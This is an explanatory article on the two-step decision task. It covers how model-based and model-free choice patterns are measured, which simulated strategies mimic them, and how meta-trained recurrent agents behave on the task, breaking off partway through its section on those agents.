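# The two-step task in meta-reinforcement-learning agents and language models: what model-based choice patterns show about goal-directed control

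## The two-step task and how its choices are read

The two-step task is a repeated choice experiment from the psychology of learning. On each trial, a person makes a first choice, which usually leads to one of two second-stage states but sometimes to the other, and then a second choice, which wins either a reward or nothing. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* to distinguish repeating whatever led to reward from looking ahead, using knowledge of where each first choice tends to lead. Researchers have since given versions of it to children, rodents and monkeys, and then to artificial neural networks and language models. They usually treat one pattern in the choices as evidence of looking ahead.

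### A trial of the original task

The participant lies in a brain scanner, sees two boxes marked with Tibetan characters, and has two seconds to pick one. Tibetan characters are used because they mean nothing to the participant. The choice leads to one of two second-stage states, which differ in colour. One character leads to the first state 70% of the time and the second state 30% of the time; the other character has the opposite odds. The likely result of a choice is called its common transition, and the unlikely result is called its rare transition. Each state then offers two options of its own, and picking one produces either a picture of a pound coin, for which the participant is paid 20 pence, or a zero.

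The transition probabilities are fixed, but each of the four second-stage options has its own reward probability, which changes by a small random amount on every trial (standard deviation 0.025) and stays between 0.25 and 0.75. The best option can therefore change, so the participant has to keep learning which one is currently best and which state to aim for with the first choice. Daw and colleagues told participants that the reward probabilities would drift and that the transition probabilities would not. They also explained that each character led mainly to one state, but participants had to learn which one. Participants completed 50 practice trials with different pictures, then 201 trials in three blocks.

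Many later versions keep this structure but add a story. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) describes a version for children in which the first choice is between two spaceships, the second-stage states are planets, and the options on each planet are aliens who may give the child treasure.

### Two ways to value the first choice

Both strategies choose actions by value, an estimate of the reward an action will bring, but they calculate the value of the first choice differently. The equations here follow *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016), with simplified notation.

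At the second stage there is nothing to tell the strategies apart. Call the current value of the chosen option Q₂ and the reward r, which is 1 or 0. The learner takes the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and moves its estimate by a fraction α of that error, the learning rate:

δ₂ = r − Q₂

Q₂ ← Q₂ + αδ₂

**Model-free control** is choosing by stored action values learned from past reward, without using knowledge of where actions lead. The stored value of a first-stage action a, written MF(a), changes only when the learner takes that action. Two errors go into the change. The first arises on arrival at the second stage, where the value of the option chosen there stands in for the reward still to come. The second is the error at the reward itself:

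δ₁ = Q₂ − MF(a)

MF(a) ← MF(a) + α(δ₁ + λδ₂)

Here Q₂ is the second-stage value before the trial's update. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the final error changes MF(a), the value of the first choice. At λ = 1, Q₂ cancels out and MF(a) moves directly towards the reward. At λ = 0, the reward has no immediate effect on MF(a) and affects it only on later trials, through the updated second-stage value. These equations do not include the transition probabilities.

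**Model-based control** works out each action's value from knowledge of where it leads and what is there. With X and Y for the two second-stage states, V for the value of the better option in a state, and P(X|a) for the probability that action a leads to X:

MB(a) = P(X|a) × V(X) + P(Y|a) × V(Y)

The learner recalculates this sum on every trial, so a change in V(X) or V(Y) immediately affects the values of both first-stage actions, including the one it did not take.

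Daw and colleagues expected people to do some of each, and so fitted a hybrid model that runs both calculations and averages them with a weight w:

Q(a) = w × MB(a) + (1 − w) × MF(a)

A learner with w = 1 is purely model-based, and one with w = 0 is purely model-free. A softmax rule then uses the averaged values to make the probability of choosing an action proportional to exp(βQ(a)). When β is 0, both actions are equally likely, and when β is large, the learner almost always takes the higher-valued action.

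### One rewarded rare transition, worked through

Suppose that action A commonly leads to state X and action B commonly leads to state Y. For simplicity, let each state have only one option worth considering, with a value of 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y. The model-based values are then

MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

MB(B) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The learner picks A, makes a rare transition to the poor state Y, and wins a reward there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of Y rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The same calculation now gives 0.74 for A and 0.66 for B. B has gained 0.28 and A only 0.12, because B usually leads to Y. With β at 5, close to the typical value in the human data, the probability of choosing A falls from 77% to 60%. The model-based learner is still more likely to choose A, so looking ahead lowers the chance of repeating the choice but does not necessarily cause a switch.

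A model-free learner credits the reward only to the action taken. Suppose its stored values also start at 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, with λ at 1. The reward raises A's value to 0.81 and leaves B's unchanged, so the probability of choosing A again rises to 90%. The experiment depends on the same event shifting the two learners' choices in opposite directions.

Repeating the arithmetic for the other three things that could have happened after choosing A gives the chance of choosing it again in each case:

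| What happened after choosing A | Model-based (w = 1) | Model-free (w = 0) | Mixture (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Common transition, no reward | 60% | 41% | 49% |
| Rare transition, reward | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 80% | 41% | 59% |

### Stay probabilities and the regression

Each row of the table gives a stay probability, which is how often a learner repeats the previous trial's first choice, sorted by that trial's reward and transition type. Papers on the task nearly always plot these as four bars, with rewarded cases on the left, unrewarded cases on the right, and common before rare in each pair. A model-free learner produces two tall bars and then two short ones. A model-based learner produces tall, short, short, tall. A mixture of the two produces taller rewarded bars overall, but the common bar is taller than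 the rare one after a reward and shorter after no reward.

The statistical test is a logistic regression on the same four cases. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, code reward R as +1 or −1 and transition T as +1 for common and −1 for rare, and fit

log-odds of staying = b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃(R × T)

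The coefficient b₁ measures how strongly reward alone makes people stay, and analysts read it as the model-free contribution. The interaction b₃ measures how strongly the effect of reward depends on the transition, and a positive b₃ is the model-based signature. In the worked example, the model-based learner has b₁ = 0 and b₃ = 0.5, the model-free learner has b₁ = 1.25 and b₃ = 0, and the mixture has b₁ = 0.75 and b₃ = 0.2. The constant b₀ is 0.9 for all three because A was the better action to begin with.

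Much of the regression's appeal is that it needs no assumptions about learning rates or any other part of the hybrid model. However, it uses only the previous trial to predict each choice. The interaction also does not establish that a learner is model-based, because some other strategies can produce it too.

An agent's earnings are no substitute for its choice patterns as evidence of model-based control. Kool and colleagues simulated the original task across a wide range of learning rates and values of β, and found no relation between w and the amount of reward won. The good options are only slightly better than the bad ones and they keep changing, so looking ahead earns hardly more than repeating what worked. Other reward schedules can give model-based learners an advantage, though it may still be small. In the macaque version of the task in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free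 reinforcement learning*, each option's reward level could change every five to nine trials, and a simulated model-based learner earned 1.30 units per trial against 1.24 for a model-free one.

### What people do

The original experiment tested 17 adults. As a group, they were more likely to stay after a reward (p < 10⁻⁸), and reward also interacted reliably with transition type (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵). Transition type had no effect of its own. Among individuals, the reward effect was positive in 14 participants, the interaction in 10, and both in only 7.

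Fits of the hybrid model also indicated a mixture of strategies. The median w was 0.39, so model-free values carried 61% of the weight in the typical participant, and the median λ was 0.57. For the group as a whole, the hybrid explained the choices better than either strategy alone. The evidence for a mixture in any individual is weaker, because each participant made only about 200 noisy choices. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a model's extra parameters improve its fit by more than chance would, favoured the hybrid over pure model-based control in 14 participants but over pure model-free control in just 5.

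The brain scans suggested that the two systems may not be fully separate. Earlier work had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to model-free prediction errors. Daw and colleagues found that this activity also tracked prediction errors computed from model-based values, more strongly in participants whose choices were more model-based.

The behavioural result has been replicated in much larger samples. Gillan and colleagues ran the task online with 548 people and then with 1,413, and found both the reward effect and the interaction each time. They also found that people stayed more often after common transitions, whatever the outcome, which neither strategy should produce in the simple account. They attribute this to learning that builds up over many trials, while the regression includes only the last one. The worked example contains an element of this explanation.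 When A leads to the poor state, the first model-free error is 0.2 − 0.62 = −0.42, which counts against A before any reward arrives, unless λ is 1.

The balance between the two strategies varies between samples. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, the mean weight on model-based values was 0.63, and the interaction coefficient (1.35) was about twice the reward coefficient (0.66). Some researchers dispute that people mix the strategies at all. In the title of a 2020 paper (listed under *Two-Stage Decision Task* in the HED Task Catalog, an online index of psychology experiments), Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare state that humans primarily use model-based inference in the task.

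Experiments that distract participants provide some evidence that the interaction reflects effortful thinking. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman review an experiment in which participants had to hold two numbers in mind on some trials of the task. On those trials, the model-based influence almost disappeared and the model-free influence remained. This fits with planning, which takes working memory, but the distraction would also impair any other strategy that needs memory.

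### From model-based to goal-directed

Many researchers treat the two-step task's model-based score as a measure of goal-directed control, a term from older work on animal learning. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) calls an action goal-directed if it depends on a belief about the action's outcome and on the current value of that outcome. The standard test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness or by feeding the rat its fill. The rat then gets the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn anything new about what pressing is now worth. If it presses less, it must have connected the lever with the food and the food with its lowered value. Rats with moderate training do press less, while rats with very long training often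 keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

The devaluation test can mislead when people still want the supposedly devalued outcome, because they will keep working for it and appear to act out of habit. Earlier studies devalued outcomes by feeding people until they were full. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) instead made the devalued outcome cost participants money, and far fewer participants appeared to act out of habit.

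The link to reinforcement learning dates from 2005, when Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, asked which kind of algorithm would pass a devaluation test. A model-based learner computes the value of pressing the lever from the value of the food it delivers, so when the food loses value, pressing does too the next time the learner computes it. A model-free learner stores only a single number for pressing, with no record of which outcome the number came from. That number stays high until the learner presses again and receives the devalued food, which cannot happen in a test without food. Model-based control therefore behaves like goal-directed action and model-free control like habit, and researchers began to use the two pairs of terms interchangeably.

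The two-step task made it possible to measure goal-directed control continuously. Daw and colleagues presented its drifting rewards as an extension of the one-shot devaluation test, since the value of a second-stage state keeps changing and researchers can check each time whether the first choice adjusts. Over 200 trials, the task gives every participant a graded score instead of the single before-and-after comparison that a devaluation test provides. Five years later, Gillan and colleagues used "goal-directed control" in their title and measured it with b₃. The abstract of the macaque study uses "goal-directed" and "model-based" as synonyms.

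This chain of inference has two weaknesses. First, the 2005 argument derives sensitivity to devaluation from model-based learning, and inferring the kind of learner from a pattern of choices requires more support. Second, the two-step task never devalues its outcomes. A coin is worth as much on the last trial as on the first, and only the chance of finding one in a given place changes. The task therefore bears much more directly on the first condition for goal-directed control, knowledge of what an action leads to, than on the second, the outcome's present value to the agent. Whether the two-step score can still stand in for a devaluation test is an empirical question, and some studies have given the same people both tests.

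### Agents that learn how to learn

Many of the artificial agents tested on the two-step task learned at two levels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the strengths of its connections, until the network does well at one task. In meta-training, the network works through many related tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the method for recurrent networks, whose activity carries over from one step to the next and so serves as a memory. Each episode presents a new task from the same family, the network's activity starts from a blank state, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase total reward over all the episodes. The experimenter then freezes the weights and presents a new task. The network can still improve during this task because its activity depends on the choices it has made and the rewards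 it has received. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, describe the trained weights as implementing a learning algorithm of their own, which runs in the network's activity.

The agent's "way of learning" can mean either the training algorithm that set the weights or the learned procedure that the frozen network carries out. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning methods, calls these the outer loop and the inner loop. The two can differ in kind, since a model-free training algorithm can produce a network whose choices on the two-step task show the model-based pattern. Such a network is more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one than after the other two outcomes.

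## What simulations show the choice pattern can and cannot separate

Researchers don't know which strategy a person or a trained network uses on the two-step task, so choice data alone cannot show whether the usual analysis identifies it correctly. In a simulation, the researcher programs a known strategy, runs it on the task for thousands of trials, and checks whether the analysis recovers it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) did this for several strategies in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* and found that programs with no forward planning can produce the model-based signature. Other simulations have found the opposite error, in which a program that only plans appears partly model-free.

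### A model-free learner with the model-based signature

Akam and colleagues wanted a version of the task suited to animals, which often give up a demanding strategy that gains them little. Looking ahead gains little in the original task. The reduced task they simulated makes common transitions more frequent (80% instead of 70%) and offers one option in each second-stage state instead of two. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap every 50 trials. With settings tuned for reward, a model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9% of trials in the reduced task and a model-free agent on 59.4%. In the original task, both were rewarded on about 56% of trials, no more often than an agent that chose randomly at the first stage and learned only at the second.

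Changing the task so that planning earned more reward created a problem for the analysis. The model-free agent (λ = 1) did not use the transition, but its stay probabilities still showed a strong interaction between reward and transition (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

The cause is what the agent had learned before the trial began. Call a first choice correct if it commonly leads to the state that currently pays 80%. Multiplying the transition and reward probabilities shows how often each event follows a correct or an incorrect choice:

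| Event | After a correct choice | After an incorrect choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% |
| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% |
| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% |

Rewarded common trials and unrewarded rare trials are four times as likely after a correct choice, while unrewarded common trials and rewarded rare trials are four times as likely after an incorrect one. Sorting trials by reward and transition therefore also sorts them by whether the choice was correct. When a model-free agent chooses correctly, its stored values usually already favour that action by a wide margin, so it is likely to repeat the action whatever has just happened. This produces an interaction between reward and transition in the stay probabilities, even though the transition did not affect what the agent learned.

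In the original task the imbalance is much smaller. If the two states have reward probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%, for example, the ratio is 5 to 3 instead of 4 to 1. Akam and colleagues found only a very small false interaction there, and they do not think it affects the published human results. In the reduced task, the false interaction also appeared when the reward probabilities drifted and when one state's probability stayed at 80%. It disappeared when both probabilities stayed at 50%, because neither choice was better.

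A previously proposed correction adds a predictor to the regression for whether the last choice was correct. In simulations, this removed the model-free agent's interaction (p = 0.67), while the model-based agent's remained at about two-thirds of its former size. With drifting rewards, the yes-or-no predictor removed only part of the false interaction, and a predictor based on the actual difference between the two reward probabilities removed the rest. The added predictor overlaps with the interaction, so the corrected regression may need more data to be reliable.

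### Reward-as-cue

In all the strategies so far, the first choice is the same situation on every trial. A learner with memory could instead treat the end of the last trial as a cue, in the way that an animal can learn to go left after one sound and right after another. The reward-as-cue agent of Akam and colleagues works like this:

1. Note which state the last trial ended in (X or Y) and whether it paid. There are four possible cues.
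2. Look up the stored values of actions A and B for that cue, and choose between them with a softmax rule.
3. After the new trial's reward r, update only the value just used: Q(cue, action) ← Q(cue, action) + α(r − Q(cue, action)).

This is model-free learning, and no part of it represents where A or B leads. However, a reward in X is evidence that X is currently the better state, and A commonly leads to X. In the reduced task, if the agent still chose at random, then after a reward in X, A would be rewarded about 60% of the time and B about 40%. With enough trials, the agent learns to choose A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and B after a reward in Y or no reward in X.

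These four responses produce the model-based signature. Suppose the agent chooses A, makes a rare transition to Y and wins. The agent responds to a reward in Y by choosing B, so it switches. Adding the correct-choice predictor does not help, because the last trial's reward and transition really do determine the next choice.

The agent also adapts to the swaps without relearning anything. When the good state changes, rewards arrive in a different place, which changes the agent's cues and therefore its choices. With settings chosen for reward, it earned more than the ordinary model-free agents.

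Akam and colleagues showed that the reward-as-cue agent can be distinguished from a model-based agent by extending the regression to include events from several trials back. The influence of a past trial on the model-based agent faded gradually with each new trial, while only the most recent trial influenced the reward-as-cue agent. On the original task, the reward-as-cue agent showed only a weak interaction between reward and transition, because a reward in one state of that task is weak evidence about which first choice is better.

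### Latent-state inference

A learner can exploit the same regularity with a longer memory. In latent-state inference, the agent assumes that the task is always in one of two hidden conditions, one in which X is the good state and one in which Y is. It keeps a probability b that X is the good state, and this number is its belief state. The version that Akam and colleagues simulated repeats the following cycle:

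1. Choose A if b is above 0.5 and B if it is below, with a fixed chance of doing the opposite.
2. Observe which state comes up and whether it pays. Let L(X) be the probability of that outcome in that state if X is good, and L(Y) the probability if Y is good. Update the belief by Bayes' rule: b ← b × L(X) / [b × L(X) + (1 − b) × L(Y)].
3. Allow for the chance h that the conditions swap before the next trial: b ← (1 − h) × b + h × (1 − b).

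Suppose that the good state pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and that they swap with probability 2.5% on each trial. The agent starts with b at 0.5, reaches Y and wins. A reward in Y has probability 0.1 if X is good and 0.9 if Y is good, so

b = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

Allowing for a swap gives 0.975 × 0.10 + 0.025 × 0.90 = 0.12. The agent will now usually choose B.

If the agent had instead reached X and won nothing, b would also have ended at 0.12, because no reward in X has the same probabilities: 0.1 if X is good and 0.9 if Y is good. The agent treats a reward in one state and no reward in the other as the same evidence.

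A second reward in Y would add to the evidence and lower b from 0.12 to 0.04. If the second visit to Y gave no reward, b would instead rise to 0.55. This is slightly above 0.5 because allowing for swaps gives recent outcomes more weight.

This calculation doesn't use the action the agent took. A reward in Y lowers b by the same amount whether the agent got there by a common transition from B or a rare one from A, and makes B the more likely next choice. The agent therefore tends to stay after the common transition and switch after the rare one, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues gave the agent a fixed rule linking each condition to an action and did not simulate how it might be learned.

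On the reduced task, the agent's choices closely resembled those of the model-based agent. They showed the interaction in both the plain and the corrected regression, the influence of past trials faded gradually, and the agent earned about as much as the model-based one. It also resembled a planner on the original task, even though it crudely simplified the four drifting probabilities to two conditions, with payoffs of 62.5% and 37.5%.

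Whether the latent-state agent counts as model-based depends on the definition. Akam and colleagues require a model that predicts the next state from the chosen action, which this agent lacks. They still call its representation "a form of world model" because it lets the agent approximate planning without simulating each action's results. They compare the agent to a commuter who has learned the best route for rush hour and the best route for other times, and can now choose between them by judging whether it is rush hour, without planning a route.

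They doubt that either strategy explains most of the human results, because people usually complete only about 200 trials and experimenters explain the task to them beforehand, whereas the link between where rewards appear and which action is best only becomes clear over many swaps. Heavily trained animals are more likely to use these strategies, as are people after long practice. In one experiment they discuss, extensive training made people's apparently model-based choices resistant to disruption by a demanding second task, as might happen if inference with a fixed rule had replaced planning. A network meta-trained over many episodes of the task has similar opportunities to learn the link.

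### Telling inference from planning

Akam and colleagues could still tell the two strategies apart by fitting both to the simulated choices. Each strategy best fitted the choices it had generated, but the differences in fit were small even with 10 sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent. Experimental data sets are usually much smaller. A real subject may also mix strategies, and is unlikely to match any fitted model exactly.

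One difference to look for is what the learner concludes about the state it did not visit. Consider a planner that stores a separate value for each state and updates only the one it visits. Let both values start at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5, and compare them with the rewards that the latent-state agent's beliefs imply:

| Last trial | Latent-state agent: X, Y | Planner with separate values: X, Y |
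|---|---|---|
| Reward in Y | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| No reward in X | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.50 |

After a reward in Y, the latent-state agent's expected reward from X falls, while the planner's stays the same. The next choice does not reveal this, because the planner's preference depends only on the gap between the two values, which is 0.25 in both rows. The difference appears later, for example if the following trial brings a reward in Y. The latent-state agent's b is then 0.04 whichever row came first, but the planner's gap is 0.375 after the first row and 0.5 after the second. With 80% common transitions and β at 5, the planner would choose A 25% of the time after the first row and 18% after the second. Detecting an effect of this size takes a lot of data.

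Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, could not tell from choices alone which of the two strategies mice used, even with 181,323 trials from 18 mice. The mice chose left or right to reach an upper or lower reward port, and each choice led to its usual port 80% of the time. The two ports' reward probabilities switched between three settings: 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, and 20% and 80%. The standard models of both strategies fitted badly because the mice responded much more to getting a reward than to missing one. After the researchers built this asymmetry into both models, neither model comparison nor fitting a mixture of the two could separate the strategies.

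Dopamine activity in the brain tends to rise when an event is better than expected. When a mouse reached one port, its dopamine response was lower if it had been rewarded at the other port on the previous trial. A planner that stored a separate value for each port would not show this drop, because a reward at one port would leave the other's value unchanged. The drop therefore fits a mouse that treats both ports as controlled by one hidden condition.

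However, this does not establish that the mice followed a fixed rule. A planner could also infer the hidden condition, use it to value both ports, and combine those values with its knowledge of the transitions. As long as the transitions stay the same, this planner prefers the same action as the latent-state agent on every trial. Evidence that an animal infers the hidden condition therefore counts against planners that do not infer it, but does not show whether the animal plans.

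### Planners that look model-free

Learners that only plan can also show an overall effect of reward on staying, the supposed mark of model-free control. One reason is that people may plan a whole sequence of actions at once, much as someone tying a shoelace carries out the steps without weighing each one. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that people on the two-step task sometimes choose a sequence such as "A, then the left option" and carry it out whichever second-stage state appears. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, worked out when this would look like model-free control.

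Suppose a learner chooses that sequence, makes a rare transition to Y, picks the left option there and wins. In the original task, the same picture of a coin follows every win, so a learner carrying out the sequence automatically may notice the coin but not the state it passed through. If so, the only change to its model is a higher probability that the sequence leads to a coin. The learner becomes more likely to choose A again, although it is planning and has no stored model-free values.

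Morris and Cushman simulated 1,000 of these planners for 125 trials each and found a clear effect of reward on staying. The effect disappeared (p = 0.57) when the planners represented each second-stage option as leading to its own end point. After a win at the end point for "left in Y", such a planner can compute that choosing B and then left is the more likely way back.

An experiment with 96 people encouraged this second representation by using payoffs from −5 to 5 points and showing on the final screen which option had produced them. Participants still showed an effect of reward (b = 0.16) alongside the interaction (b = 0.29). There were also signs that they chose actions as sequences. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice tended to repeat the second too, and to make it faster, even if they had landed in a different state.

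In another experiment, with 197 people, both first choices had the same 20% chance of leading to an extra state. A planner choosing between them should ignore rewards in that state, because both choices are equally likely to lead there. Participants were nevertheless more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward there, although their use of sequences followed the pattern expected from planning. Morris and Cushman conclude that people choose sequences by planning and single actions partly by model-free learning. Sequences may inflate the apparent model-free contribution in the original task, but they do not account for all of it.

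Agents that only plan can also look model-free if their model of the task is wrong. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated such agents. One treated a particular first-stage symbol as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. If that symbol is A, the agent mostly chooses B. When B leads to its common state Y and the agent is rewarded, each 1-point rise in the value of Y adds 0.7 to the value of B and only 0.15 to that of A, so the agent becomes much more likely to choose B again. When B leads to its rare state X and the agent is rewarded, each 1-point rise in the value of X adds 0.3 to B and 0.35 to A, so the two almost cancel. On average, then, reward makes the agent more likely to repeat its usual choice.

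Another of their agents learned quickly after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2), as if rare transitions were accidents that mattered less. So a reward strongly favoured repeating the first choice after a common transition, but only weakly favoured switching after a rare one. Fits of the hybrid model classified both planners as mixtures of model-based and model-free control.

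Akam and colleagues usually gave their simulated model-based agent the transition probabilities, but in a related case it estimated them from experience. When the estimate depended mainly on the latest transition, reward and transition each had a larger effect than their interaction on whether the agent repeated its first-step choice.

In the blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare describe how they came to suspect that people misunderstood the task. In one of their own experiments, people became less likely to repeat a choice after a reward, in a way that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a physical reason for each rare transition. They tested two versions, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, with the same probabilities as the original task. The median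 weights on model-based values were 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment. On this basis, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that well-instructed people show little or no simple model-free influence.

The two versions with stories had only 45 participants in total, and the finding has not always replicated. When 59 people at a Madrid university did the magic-carpet version with the improved instructions, their choices again looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free control. Excluding those who failed a comprehension question made no meaningful difference. People who have a wrong model of the task can make choices that look model-free, but it is uncertain how much of the human reward effect this explains.

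### Why planning earns so little in the original task

Kool and colleagues traced the small payoff from planning to five features of the original design:

- Reward probabilities stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so two options differ by only about 0.17 on average. Letting them range from 0 to 1 doubles this.
- The probabilities drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. A moderately faster drift favours planning, but if it is too fast nobody can learn the values.
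- Rare transitions often take a planner to the state it was trying to avoid.
- Each state has two options, so both states are likely to contain a fairly good one. This makes the first choice less important, and the first choice is the only place where planning helps.
- A single win or loss carries little information about an option's reward probability, so the planner works from poor estimates.

Fixing any one of these made little difference. Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of the five fixes, and the relation between planning and reward was much stronger with all five than with any four. Across the range of learning rates and choice randomness they tested, the relation with all five fixes was about 230 times as strong as in the original task.

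Their new task begins each trial in one of two starting states, each with its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each planet has one alien, which gives between −4 and 5 points, and the number drifts from trial to trial. The task has no rare transitions, so the test is whether people apply what they learn with one pair of ships to the other pair.

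Online participants did either the new task or the original, and 381 remained after exclusions. The median weight on model-based values was 0.48 in the new task and 0.27 in the original. People with higher weights earned more in the new task (r = 0.55), but not reliably in the original (r = 0.10). Kool and colleagues suggest that people plan more when planning earns them more, though they acknowledge that predictable transitions or the possibility of losing points might have prompted the extra planning instead.

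Stay probabilities are less useful in the new task because a purely model-free agent and one that mixes model-free and model-based control produce the same general pattern. Researchers therefore have to fit a model to the whole history of choices. When Kool and colleagues tested the fitting method on 200 simulated agents, the estimated weights correlated at 0.68 with the true ones.

They also compared their design with Akam and colleagues' reduced task, where planning increases reward too, but mainly for agents with low learning rates and little randomness in their choices. They were also concerned that people might learn to predict the regular swaps. Randomly drifting rewards prevent this and leave no simple pair of conditions for latent-state inference to track.

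### Task variants and what each strategy predicts

Researchers can separate some of these strategies by changing the task in ways that a fixed rule handles badly. The table gives predictions for the simple form of each strategy, where latent-state inference uses two hidden conditions and the planner keeps a separate value for each state.

| Strategy | Transition probabilities reverse | Several starting states | A block in which both states pay 80% |
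|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free control | Slowly relearns which action pays | Learns separately for each starting state | Repeats whichever action was rewarded |
| Reward-as-cue | No stable rule to learn | Carries over, after training on each starting state | Follows the last outcome |
| Latent-state inference | Applies a rule that is wrong after each reversal | Carries over, with a rule for each starting state | Treats reward and no reward as equally informative |
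| Model-based control | Adjusts once it has learned the new transitions | Carries over by calculation | Reacts little to a reward and strongly to a missing one |

Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task that does this. From time to time, the common and rare transitions swap. If A now leads mostly to Y, an agent should choose A after a reward in Y, where before it should have chosen B. Over many reversals, A and B are rewarded equally often after each cue, so the reward-as-cue agent cannot learn which one to choose. The latent-state agent still infers correctly that Y is the good state, but its rule then selects B, which now leads mostly to X.

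A more elaborate latent-state agent could still succeed. It would need four hidden conditions, because either state can be the good one and the transitions can run either way. It would also have to track which action led to which state and learn that A is correct in two of the four conditions. Inference would therefore be harder to learn but still possible, particularly with a lot of training. Such an agent would track much of what a planner's model contains. It would differ mainly because it would look up an action for each condition instead of calculating the actions' values.

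Using several starting states, each with its own pair of spaceships, separates planning from model-free learning. A reward won with one pair should affect a planner's next choice equally whichever pair it is offered, but for a model-free learner it changes only the value of the ship it took. Raw stay probabilities separate the two imperfectly, because when a planet stays rewarding for a long time, a model-free learner also learns to favour the right ship in both pairs. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) varied how much planning increased reward by changing how often the starting states alternated. People trained with frequent alternation became more model-based.

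A latent-state agent that has learned a rule for each pair of ships carries over what it learns from one pair to the other as fully as a planner does, so this design alone does not distinguish the two. A new pair of ships could distinguish them if the agent learned where the ships go without ever earning a reward with them. A planner could then choose correctly at once, while the latent-state agent would have no rule for the new pair.

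Adding reward conditions can test whether a learner assumes that exactly one state is good. The 50% blocks in the mouse experiment did not settle this, partly because the two ports' probabilities always moved in opposite directions. Blocks in which both states are good, or both poor, would be a stronger test. When both states are rewarded 80% of the time, the planner's values settle around 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward then raises a state's value only to 0.9, while a missing reward lowers it to 0.4. When both are rewarded 20% of the time, the asymmetry reverses, and a reward changes the value more than a missing reward does. An agent that assumes one 80% state and one 20% state would treat the two outcomes as equally strong evidence in both blocks. A constant bias towards rewards, like that of the mice, would not reverse between the blocks either. However, a latent-state agent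 trained on all these combinations could learn to treat the states separately and also show the reversal, so the blocks would have to be new to the learner when it is tested.

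## Choice experiments with meta-trained recurrent agents

In 2016, researchers at DeepMind trained a small recurrent network on the two-step task with a model-free algorithm, froze its weights, and found the model-based signature in its choices. They found it again in 2018, in a version of the task designed for rats. Two later projects gave similar agents a long-term memory or a penalty on complicated behaviour, and found more varied choice patterns. Model-free training can therefore produce choices that look model-based. It is less clear that the networks plan, because the transition probabilities never changed in most of these experiments, so a network could do well just by learning which action to take when each state is the more rewarding one.

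### The 2016 experiment

In the task used in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the agent chooses between two actions at the first stage and makes no choice at the second. Each action leads to its own common state 75% of the time and to the other state 25% of the time. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The more rewarding state is chosen at random at the start of each episode and stays the same for all 10 trials. Nothing else differs between episodes, so the "family of related tasks" on which the network trains consists of only two tasks.

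The network has 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Each unit keeps its stored value from one step to the next, and learned gates control when it discards that value or adds to it. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the last reward and the number of steps so far. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate V of the reward still to come.

The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, compares this estimate with the rewards that actually follow:

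R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

δ_t = R_t − V_t

The discount γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the action just taken more likely in the same circumstances if δ is positive, and less likely if δ is negative. It also moves V towards R and gives a small bonus for keeping the choices varied. The algorithm is model-free because no part of it predicts which state an action will lead to.

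However, the "circumstances" include whatever the network's activity retains from earlier trials. The algorithm traces the effect of each weight back through all 20 steps of an episode and can therefore change how an early reward affects later choices.

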